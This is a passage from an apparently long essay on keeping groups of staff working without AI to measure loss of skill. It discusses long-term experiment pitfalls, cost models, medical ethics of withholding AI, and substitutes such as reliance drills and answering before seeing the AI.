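- Logs: record AI use on work accounts in both groups, since the dilution formula needs both shares. A low figure in the exposed group also weakens the comparison.
- Separate teams: keep holdout members away from AI users where possible, but draw both groups' cases from the same queue.
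- Anonymous reporting: at every round of tests, ask both groups how often they used AI and for what, and promise not to punish anyone for the answers. Have someone outside the management line collect them.
- A published compliance rate: report the share of members who kept to the rules, how the institution measured it, and the dated definition of "unassisted". If two methods disagree as widely as they did at ICML, publish both figures.

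## Whether the comparison still means anything after several years

An institution that settles everything on that checklist can start with a fair comparison. But over the next five years, members will leave, the work will change, and new recruits will have learned with AI. Even if nobody cheats, the comparison can stop measuring what it did at the start.

A short trial would avoid most of this, but some effects take years to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what experts from 15 online platforms know about the problem. In one case, Facebook gave a random group of users a news feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. The experts think such reversals are rare, and Netflix found that in 95% of its experiments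 it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. It is more common for an effect to change in size. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

### How a holdout goes stale

Suppose the hospital holds out 20 reviewers, who catch 78% of faulty plans on average. The weakest four average 70% and the other 16 average 80%. The weakest four find working without AI hardest, so they leave for a hospital that allows it. The holdout's average rises to 80%, although nobody has improved. If the exposed reviewers still catch 70%, the apparent loss of skill grows from 8 points to 10, and a manager could conclude that AI is doing more harm every year.

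The hospital then fills the vacancies with four recruits who catch 66%:

| Holdout | Members | Average caught |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 78% |
| After the weakest fifth leaves | 16 | 80% |
| After four recruits join | 20 | 77% |

Reading only the first and last rows gives the false impression that almost nothing happened. To avoid this mistake, the hospital should compare people's scores with their own earlier ones. The 16 who stayed averaged 80% both before and now, so their skill has not changed.

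Recruits can also change what the comparison measures. Suppose recruits who join a hospital in 2027 catch 60% of faulty plans on their first day, and those who join in 2031, after using AI throughout their training, catch 52%. In both years, those who then use AI there end up 5 points behind those who don't. Comparison with the holdout correctly shows the 5-point gap, but not the 8 points that the later recruits lost before they arrived, because that loss affects both groups.

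Training in physics is already changing. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research problems, some of which would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers. They think supervisors should now set such problems only if everyone understands that the point is to work through them rather than to get the result.

The work and the tool will also change. If the hospital fully automates the easy plans, exposed reviewers will see only difficult ones while the holdout still practises on the full mix. Someone who has used AI since 2026 has worked with versions that later recruits will never use, so her loss of skill may be a poor guide to theirs. Sigerson and colleagues say the platforms have not solved the problem of treatments that change during an experiment.

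Members of the holdout group also know they are being studied. After four years as one of the hospital's unaided reviewers, a person may take pride in the role and prepare for the tests, while colleagues who use AI treat them as a chore. Some of the gap between the groups' scores would then come from effort. The hospital can check for this by comparing each group's test results with its routine work. If the holdout group does much better on tests than on ordinary cases and the group using AI doesn't, effort is a likely reason.

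### Facebook's users without adverts

In the longest-running comparable case, Facebook began keeping a random 0.5% of its users free of adverts in their news feeds in 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, compared 53,083 people with and without adverts after nine years. They offered each person a random sum, from $5 to $100, to give up Facebook for a month, and told everyone that some of the offers would be real. The median user without adverts wanted $31.95 and the median user with adverts wanted $31.04. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18 or more.

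The group remained usable for so long because it needed almost no upkeep. When someone joins Facebook, a calculation on their user ID permanently assigns them to one of the two groups, so both keep gaining new users without anyone having to volunteer, work harder or remember a rule.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still had to check whether adverts had driven away the people who disliked them most. Users with adverts had been members slightly longer, and the median length of membership differed by only 11 days. The researchers then recalculated the result after adding enough hypothetical long-standing users to the group without adverts to remove this difference. The result stayed non-significant whether they assumed that the added users all put the lowest value on Facebook or the highest.

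The survey was the weaker part of the study because it took people some effort to complete. Among users who saw the invitation, 3.1% of those without adverts and 2.4% of those with adverts completed the survey, and the researchers had to reweight the answers. Facebook's logs, which did not depend on anyone's cooperation, showed that people with adverts spent 9.4% less time on the site, a difference that the survey alone would have missed. Institutions should likewise use results that they already record, such as detection rates in colonoscopy, alongside any special test.

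Staff are much harder to keep in a holdout group than Facebook users are. A dosimetrist knows she is in the holdout, has more work to do because of it, and can resign. Departments also have far fewer people to draw on, so a 0.5% holdout in a department of 40 would be less than one person.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their study shows what happens when one user stops seeing adverts while everyone else still sees them, not what Facebook would be like without adverts. Similarly, a reviewer who works without AI in 2031 will have colleagues, textbooks and equipment that AI has influenced. Comparing her with an AI user can show what using AI does to one reviewer, but not what the profession would have become without AI.

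### The people missing from Microsoft's experiments

Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that the results of long experiments may reflect flaws in the comparison more than any true difference. Their examples from Microsoft include selection bias, survivorship bias (counting only the people who remain) and unstable cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Microsoft explains in its advice to experimenters that a user who clears her cookies can land in the other group on her next visit. Similarly, a holdout member at a hospital might be promoted into a team that uses AI. The hospital should keep counting her in her original group, as it does with people who cheat.

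Losing even about 1% of one group's users can reverse the result of a comparison, as happened in a test on Microsoft's MSN home page. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, describes how the company compared a panel of 12 rotating stories with a panel of 16. The version with 12 seemed to get far more clicks, but the version with 16 had 49.8% of the users instead of the planned 50%. Its heaviest users had become so active that Microsoft's software classified them as bots and removed them. Once the team fixed this, the version with 16 was much better.

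Microsoft now checks the size of both groups against the plan before it analyses any experiment. That check would not have helped the hospital in the earlier example, because the hospital had replaced everyone who left and its group still had 20 members. But with a group that small, a hospital, unlike a website, can talk to each person who leaves and ask them to take a last test.

People can also drop out before a study begins. Kohavi gives the example of hormone therapy after menopause, which seemed to protect women from heart disease in large observational studies. A randomised trial found the opposite. The risk is highest when women start the treatment, and those who died early were less likely to be included in the observational studies. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it set up a holdout five years after adopting AI and compared it with staff who had used AI all along. The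 comparison would leave out anyone who had done badly with AI and left in the first year.

### Ways to keep the comparison fresh

Rotating the membership prevents people from getting tired of the holdout. Spotify (2020) does this with its users. At the start of each quarter, it picks a new group that gets none of that quarter's new features. At the end, it gives part of the group all the successful features at once, compares that part with the rest, and then releases everyone. Each user misses new features only briefly, and many users share the burden, but three months is too short to measure effects that take a year. Rotating staff also has the drawbacks already described: lost skill may return slowly, and nobody stays unexposed to AI.

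Overlapping cohorts are better for measuring slow effects. The hospital could have a few recruits each year work without AI for three years. Suppose the 2027 cohort catches 75% of faulty plans after two years without AI, and the 2029 cohort catches 71% at the same stage. Neither cohort has used AI at the hospital, so the 4-point fall may come from their education. But a test that became 2 points harder every year would produce the same fall. The hospital therefore needs to keep some test cases the same every year. Because each cohort is small, it also needs to wait for results from more cohorts before drawing conclusions.

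A fixed archive of past cases and verdicts, like the ministry's set of grant applications, can provide those cases. It also preserves the judgment of people who never used AI, even after the last of them has retired. The hospital should store their reasons as well as their verdicts, since nobody will be able to ask them later. An archive loses relevance as treatments and machines change, and it also preserves old mistakes. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of physics problems that its makers plan to keep extending, has a sensible rule for this. With each update, the makers recheck the assumptions, reference solutions and scoring criteria, and they keep records of every version.

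Current staff can find some of the old mistakes by re-marking old work without seeing the original marks. There can be many. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 152 cases from three sets of physics problems in which an AI model had apparently failed. In 148 of them, the question, the answer key or the grading was wrong. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is equal.

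The physicists looked only at answers that had counted as wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had counted as right. An institution should re-mark a random sample that includes cases on which everyone agreed. Both groups should do the marking, as in the ministry's blind cross-grading, because if only the exposed group rejects a verdict, the reason may be that its standards have changed.

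| Remedy | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating membership | Members' willingness to take part | Slow effects, and a group that has never used AI |
| Overlapping cohorts | Evidence of how new recruits differ from earlier ones | Precision, because each cohort is small |
| Fixed archive | The old standard, after the people who set it have left | Relevance, as the work changes |
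| Re-marking old work | A sound answer key | An independent standard, if the markers have changed too |

A small department should start with the archive, which costs little but has to be built before everyone uses AI. Overlapping cohorts make sense only for an institution that hires enough people each year or can share a test with others.

### When unaided people cannot check the AI's work

All these remedies assume that somebody can work out the right answer without AI, which is becoming doubtful in parts of physics. Chandra and colleagues gathered 50 unpublished problems from specialists, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right. Several of those 49 at first appeared wrong, but when the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions.

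The specialists found these errors because the AI disagreed with them. If both had made the same mistake, probably nobody would have noticed. Some of the specialists had also used AI to solve their problems, so their solutions were never a purely human standard.

A few errors in an answer key can reverse the result of a holdout. Suppose a test has 100 cases and the key is wrong on five. Members of the holdout learned from the same senior staff who wrote the key, so they make the same five mistakes. Members of the exposed group learned the right answers to those five from the AI and remember them when they work without it. Both groups get 75 of the other 95 cases right. The holdout is therefore marked as scoring 80 and the exposed group 75, when the correct scores are 75 for the holdout and 80 for the exposed group.

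| | Score using the faulty key | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 80 | 75 |
| Exposed group | 75 | 80 |

The hospital would report that AI had cost its staff 5 points of skill when it had in fact taught them something.

A holdout can still show whether people have changed, as long as the test stays within what people can do and the testers know the answers. Testers know the answers when they plant the errors themselves. A physics department, for example, could plant a wrong sign or a formula for the wrong number of dimensions and see whether researchers who use AI can still spot it.

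The holdout can't show whether the AI is right about work that unaided people can't follow. If a member rejects a long AI calculation, the calculation may be wrong or she may have misunderstood it. Her approval would also be weak evidence. Adding members wouldn't help if they all lack the same knowledge.

For mathematics, computer-checked proof is a much better check. A proof-checking program verifies every step, whoever or whatever wrote it. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the open problems that AI has solved. OpenAI released a formal proof in September 2026. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. The program would accept a perfect proof of the wrong statement, so this skill is worth testing in both groups.

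Most work has no such proof. *PHYRD* cautions that numerical agreement alone does not validate an analytical argument, and Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers. Later outcomes can settle some questions. A hospital can see whether a tumour came back after treatment, and a weather service can see whether the storm arrived. But outcomes may take years, and the hospital never learns what would have happened under the plan it rejected.

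Neither proof nor outcomes can decide which problems deserve attention. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents don't yet share physicists' taste in problems and tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers couldn't measure this, and others may have found otherwise. Every year, a department could ask people who work with AI and people who work without it to rank the same research proposals, and see whether the AI users' rankings are moving towards the AI's preferences.

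### When to redesign or end a holdout

Long holdouts can easily outlive their purpose. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that they had become increasingly popular at LinkedIn, where most ran for a long time and ended without anyone learning anything. They advise starting one only with a clear learning objective. An institution should also review its holdout every year and look for these signs:

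- The missing scores could overturn the result. In the earlier example, 16 of the original 20 members remain and average 80%. If the four who left would now score anywhere from 60% to 90%, the full group would average between 76% and 82%. The exposed group's 70% is still at least 6 points lower, so the finding survives. If ten had left and the other ten averaged 80%, the range would be 70% to 85%, and the loss could be zero. The hospital should then recruit a new cohort.
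- The groups no longer do the same work. If the holdout still plans for a machine that the hospital is retiring, its members should move to the new one. Everyone should take a fresh baseline test, and the hospital should treat the result as a new comparison.
- All the recruits learned with AI before they arrived. The holdout can still measure the effect of using AI at work, but the hospital should stop presenting it as a picture of life without AI and use the archive for that purpose.
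- Both groups score close to guesswork. The task has moved beyond unaided people, and the institution should check it by proof or outcomes instead.
- Managers can't name a decision that the next result would change. The institution should end the holdout and let its members use the tool.

When the hospital ends a holdout, it could give AI to a random half of the members first and test both halves without it a year later. This would compare people with an established skill who had used AI with those who had not, a comparison that the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies lacked. If the hospital later doubts that the result still holds, it can withdraw the tool from some members again, as Microsoft does with features to check its earlier results.

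## What it costs, who bears the cost, and what could replace it

The largest loss from a holdout is usually the work its members don't get done. The institution also needs a second set of tools and procedures, someone to manage them, and people to write, sit and mark the tests. For *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 investigators with experience of testing AI for diabetic eye screening. One pointed out that a trial with two arms means running two workflows, often in a clinic already short of time. Clients may get slower or worse service from people without AI, and members' careers may suffer.

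### A budget for a department of 200

Suppose a department of 200 people wants to know whether AI is eroding their skill. It could have ten of them (5%) work without AI all year, or give all 200 two test days a year without it. In this invented budget, everyone works 220 days a year and produces 20% less without AI. A person's daily output with AI counts as one unit, and so does a day's pay.

| Cost | Ten people held out | Two test days for everyone |
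|---|---|---|
| Output lost in ordinary work | 10 × 220 × 20% = 440 | 0 |
| Output lost on test days | 50 (ten members and 40 colleagues, one day each) | 200 × 2 = 400 |
| Payment to members, at 5% of salary | 10 × 220 × 5% = 110 | 0 |
| Separate tools and management | 60 | 10 |
| Writing and checking the cases | 40 | 80 |
| Marking, at a tenth of a day per test | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 705 | 530 |

Both totals are small, at 1.6% and 1.2% of the department's 44,000 working days. But the holdout's total rises as AI tools improve. The two totals are equal if people produce 12% less without AI. If they produce only half as much, the holdout's total is 1,365 units, while the total for test days is still 530.

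The two options also differ in what they can show. On the assumptions of the earlier colonoscopy example, with 100 cases per person, comparing ten held-out people with 40 exposed ones could reliably reveal a gap only if it were at least 7 or 8 points. Testing everyone could reveal a year-to-year change of about 2 points in the average and identify individuals who need help, but it could not show that AI caused the change. If the department cares only about the average, it can test a random 50 people instead of all 200. This would cut the total from 530 units to about 200 and could still reveal a change of about 4 points.

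### Why a better tool makes skill look like a poor investment

The budget leaves out the value of skill, which is hard to see while the tool works. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation decides in each period how much to spend on practice and training, and it pays for the errors that get through. The model measures skill in units of d′², the square of the index used earlier to set test sizes.

Extra skill prevents fewer errors when the tool already catches most of them. Suppose staff skill rises from two units above the untrained level to three, at a 5% false-alarm rate. By the model's formula, staff then catch 12 more of every 100 errors with no tool, 7.5 more with the weakest tool, and 0.1 more with the strongest. Practice also takes people off faster assisted work, so the organisation with the strongest tool stops paying for it and keeps only a little cheap training.

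These are simulated results, not measurements:

| | Weakest tool | Middle tool | Strongest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice kept, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors found while the tool works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors found five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors found ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

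During outages, the organisation with the strongest tool misses 41.3% of its errors, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest tool. This isn't due to carelessness, because the organisation bears the full consequences of its errors and, over a long run of working periods and outages, misses 8.8% of them, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest tool. Most of the danger comes early in an outage, because the organisation starts to retrain people as soon as the tool fails.

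Suppose a regulator in the simulation requires every organisation to be able to find at least 50% of errors whenever its tool fails. Organisations with the two weaker tools already keep enough skill to do this, so the rule adds nothing to their costs. With the strongest tool, it raises the organisation's costs, which include the harm from errors, by about 15%. Those costs are still about a third lower than those of the organisation with the middle tool. The savings from a better tool therefore easily cover the cost of meeting the requirement, but an organisation that minimises its expected costs won't keep the extra skill voluntarily.

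The gap is wider if someone else suffers from the errors. If an organisation using the middle tool bears only 30% of the harm and patients or customers bear the rest, it keeps so little skill that it finds 23% of errors when the tool first fails, instead of 50%.

A promise to retrain people after a failure does not meet such a minimum, because training takes time to work. In the example given earlier, an organisation that loses 10% of its skill per period must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372 units to still have 1 just before new training takes effect, four periods after the failure. More generally:

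skill needed at the start = skill required ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods until training helps − 1)

Under the rule, the 50% guarantee requires about 4.0 units instead of 2.46, given the simulation's loss of 15% per period and the same four-period delay. Staff would have to find about 66% of errors on the first day of an outage to be sure of finding 50% in the fourth period. A lower starting rate would be enough if trainees were about to qualify, or if working through the outage kept staff in practice.

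An organisation can also accept more false alarms during an outage. If the organisation with the strongest tool lets its reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they find 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. This creates a lot of unnecessary rework, which may be tolerable for a week.

All of this rests on invented inputs, including a tool that is unavailable a fifth of the time. The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the tool works. If one software update both breaks the tool and introduces errors, an organisation that minimises its expected costs will have kept too little skill. A fixed minimum level of skill is safer in that case, because it can be set without guessing how often such updates will happen.

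### When another employer gets the benefit

Singh and colleagues instead assume that when an AI outperforms a worker, the worker's skill benefits a single firm only if the AI fails. A more reliable AI therefore gives the firm less reason to keep that worker involved, but making the AI better at the task doesn't. In Gan and Gan's model, making the AI better at the task does reduce that reason, because people add evidence even while the tool works. Gan and Gan's assumption seems closer to a hospital where staff review every plan, though Singh and colleagues' may suit a system that runs without review.

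Singh and colleagues also work out how much of the work must pass through a person to keep that person's skill steady:

share needed = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here γ is how fast skill fades without involvement, φ is how fast people learn, and π is how often the AI fails. With values from one of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.3, φ = 0.5), a person must stay involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, but in 92% if it fails 5% of the time, because a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from.

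*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies this rule to radiology and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from AI, which would give up most of the software's benefit. The figure assumes that people learn only from failures. If they also learn from checking correct AI answers, they need less unaided work, but the share they need still rises as the AI becomes more reliable, unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. The nine-in-ten figure is therefore too uncertain to use for staffing, but the rise with reliability is a reason to keep a small, well-practised reserve instead of trying to maintain everyone's skills.

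Workers also take their skills with them when they change jobs. In one example from Singh and colleagues, two otherwise identical firms compete for the same workers, but one keeps them fully involved and the other doesn't involve them at all. The first earns 7.465 per worker and the second 7.732, because the second hires people whom the first has trained. A hospital that runs a holdout is in a similar position to the first firm, since its rivals can read the results and recruit its members. This strengthens the case for the pooled holdouts described earlier, in which several hospitals each contribute a few people. A regulator or professional body could also pay for a holdout.

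### When patients may go without AI

Medical researchers usually justify assigning treatments at random with the principle of equipoise, which *Evidence-based uncertainty* defines as genuine, rational uncertainty about which of two treatments is better for a condition. Individual doctors may have strong preferences, as long as informed experts reasonably disagree. The experts don't have to be evenly split. *Rejoinder* argues that if 40% of experts favour a treatment and may ethically give it to their own patients, a trial may ethically assign it to some patients at random.

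That uncertainty can shrink while a trial is running. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers ran an interim safety analysis on the first 80,033 women. According to Sánchez, screening with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), but it was good evidence that AI was not making detection worse. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the final results, AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening caught 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support also reduced the reading work by 44.2%.

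After results like these, a screening programme would struggle to justify keeping a permanent group without AI. The trial's final detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so screening 5,000 women without AI would find about seven fewer cancers. The harm to those women is less certain. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

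When an AI tool finds more cancers, a woman whose scan goes to an unaided reader gets a worse reading today, while other people benefit later from what is learned. A hospital might reply that nobody knows whether AI erodes radiologists' skill, but that uncertainty doesn't change which reading is better for her. Research ethics allows people to accept small risks for the sake of others if they consent. That could justify withholding a tool that mainly saves time, but it is a poor reason to withhold one that finds more cancers.

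Colonoscopy is less clear-cut. In the Polish study, doctors using the software found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had a few months earlier without it. A clinic with similar results could be unsure whether its patients are better off with a doctor who uses the software every day or one who has never used it.

Even where AI clearly helps, there are two ways to observe unaided work without denying anyone the benefit. Before launch, a hospital can run the tool in "shadow mode". *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in this mode the tool processes real cases, but nobody's care depends on the output. This gives the hospital unaided baseline scores on current patients. After launch, people can work first and let the AI check them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in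 which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Patients still benefit from the AI, and the hospital gets a record of what its radiologists found unaided. However, the radiologists still learn from the AI in the discussions, so they are not a group that has never been exposed to it.

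Consent becomes more important with time. One investigator told Youssef and colleagues that it is hard to say what "usual care" means once a health system has an AI. A patient in 2026 may expect a doctor to work without AI, but by 2031 that could be unusual. If so, the hospital should tell patients in the holdout that their doctor is working without AI, and let them choose care that uses it.

A holdout also needs a stopping rule. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* argues that equipoise is a weaker guide for "immortal" trials, which have no fixed end, and for trials that change as results come in. A standing holdout has both features, because the tool keeps improving. The hospital should set an end date and have an independent committee compare patients' outcomes on fixed dates and after every major new version of the tool. If the committee checks five times and uses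 the usual 5% significance level each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, so the early checks need a stricter threshold.

Some patients would benefit from a holdout, because a hospital that keeps a few people practised in working without AI can honour a patient's refusal of it. In the survey for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, many respondents thought patients should be able to refuse AI. One asked what that right would mean if people had lost the skill to report scans by hand.

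### What it does to the people held out

The budget above pays members an extra 5%. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If members wanted an extra 29% to work without AI, these payments would rise from 110 units to 638, and the total cost of the holdout would rise from 705 units to 1,233.

Money can't make up for every disadvantage of being in a holdout group. A manager who compares a member's output with that of colleagues who use AI will promote the colleagues. The institution should compare members only with one another, and record promotions in both groups to check that this is happening. Members may also fall behind in using AI tools. A fixed term followed by paid training would limit this.

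Singh and colleagues instead model unaided practice as a perk. In their model, people prefer jobs that build their skill, and the firm that offers more practice attracts more of them. But they assume that pay depends on what a person can do without AI. If employers mainly pay for managing AI agents, a year in the holdout makes someone less employable. They cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Employers may therefore come to pay more for unaided skill, but noticing deskilling doesn't guarantee that they will.

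How much people lose by working without AI probably depends on their career stage. For a recruit, two years of planning treatments by hand could be the best training the hospital offers. A dosimetrist with twenty years' experience already has the skill and would mostly give up speed.

### What could replace a holdout

Several cheaper methods can detect some kinds of drift, but none of them shows how good a recruit would have become without AI. Measuring that requires people who learned without it.

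| Substitute | What it can detect | What else it misses without a never-exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors, with the tool off | Loss of skill at finding the planted kinds of error | Whether AI caused the loss |
| Reliance drills | Growing automation bias | Whether people miss errors through trust in the tool or lost skill |
| Outages | A fall in the department's ability to cope | Whether the work was simply harder that day |
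| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Changes in judgment and values on real cases, and deference to the AI | Whether people's first answers would have changed anyway |
| Oral or video explanation | Loss of understanding | Whether people explained their work any better before AI |

Seeded errors work best when the institution uses them twice, once with the tool on and once with it off. It also helps to record the tool's own score on the same cases, as Gan and Gan recommend. If that score drops, the tool has become less accurate without anyone noticing, perhaps because the work has changed. However, seeded errors test only whether people can find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Planting wrong doses, for example, doesn't test whether hospital staff would notice a tumour outlined on the wrong scan.

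A reliance drill plants the error in the AI's advice while people are using it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In their main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. The procedure has five steps:

1. The organisation decides what kind of mistake to introduce. It should be small but matter to the patient's health.
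2. It assesses the risk. The email system blocks the faulty message from going out, and doctors can suspend drills when a reply is urgent. Where any deception is too dangerous, as in nuclear command, the drill takes place only in training.
3. In about one email in a thousand, the AI secretly follows an instruction to insert a mistake. A doctor who tries to send the message fails the drill.
4. Investigators look for side effects. Staff may become anxious, distrust good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.
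5. Doctors who fail get a warning first, then a course if they keep failing. If many fail, the organisation changes the procedure or removes the tool.

Sending one drill per thousand emails is safe, but results accumulate slowly. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day for 220 days a year would face 11 drills, and it takes about 96 to estimate a failure rate to within 10 percentage points either way. A department of 20 doctors would get 220 drills a year, which is enough to estimate the department's failure rate but not to judge any one doctor.

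A harder problem is that failing a drill can mean either over-reliance or lost skill. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A doctor who can no longer spot the AI's mistake would not have done better alone, so by this definition she is not over-reliant, even though she fails the drill. To find out why she failed, the organisation must also test her on similar cases without AI. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students comparing AI with drills, AI without drills, and no AI. They report no results, so it is unknown whether drills make people more careful or just more suspicious.

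Outages cost nothing to arrange, but people can often get through one by postponing the hard cases, which makes their department look more capable without AI than it is. The customer-support outages described earlier were informative because agents who had used the assistant could be compared with agents who never had, during the same outage. Once everyone uses AI, an institution loses that comparison, though it can still compare long-standing users with recent ones if it records who handled what.

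Making people answer first is probably the best substitute for tracking judgment and values, because it yields unaided verdicts on real cases all year round. The ministry could see whether its officials' first answers on hardship grants are moving towards the tool's. It could also count how often officials change a verdict after seeing the AI's and, where the facts later become clear, check whether the change was in the right direction. The method gives up the time AI would have saved, so it makes sense to use it on a random sample. In the department of 200, doing 5% of everyone's work this way would lose about 440 units of output, as much as holding out ten people, plus the time to read the AI's answers afterwards. Clients would still get the AI's help. But people may take less care if they know the AI will check them, and their first answers would then understate their skill.

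A different test is to ask people to explain work that AI helped them produce, to see whether they understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for 2027. Its organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

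The method is manageable even at this scale. STOC's *Submissions* lists 1,665 papers, so the videos run to roughly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if one person watches each video. It is also fairly easy to get around, because authors may use AI to organise the talk and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A hospital could instead ask a dosimetrist, live and without notes, why she rejected the obvious beam angle and what would change her mind.

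STOC's organisers call the rules experiments, and decisions on papers are not due until February 2027. The *Call for Papers* also requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI, so the committee could compare the talks of authors who used it with those of authors who didn't. But authors chose whether to use AI, and those who understood the problem poorly may have needed it more, so a difference between the talks wouldn't show that AI caused it. The video requirement is new, so STOC has no earlier review videos for comparison. An institution whose senior staff trained without AI can still record them explaining a set of standard cases, then ask later recruits to explain the same cases.
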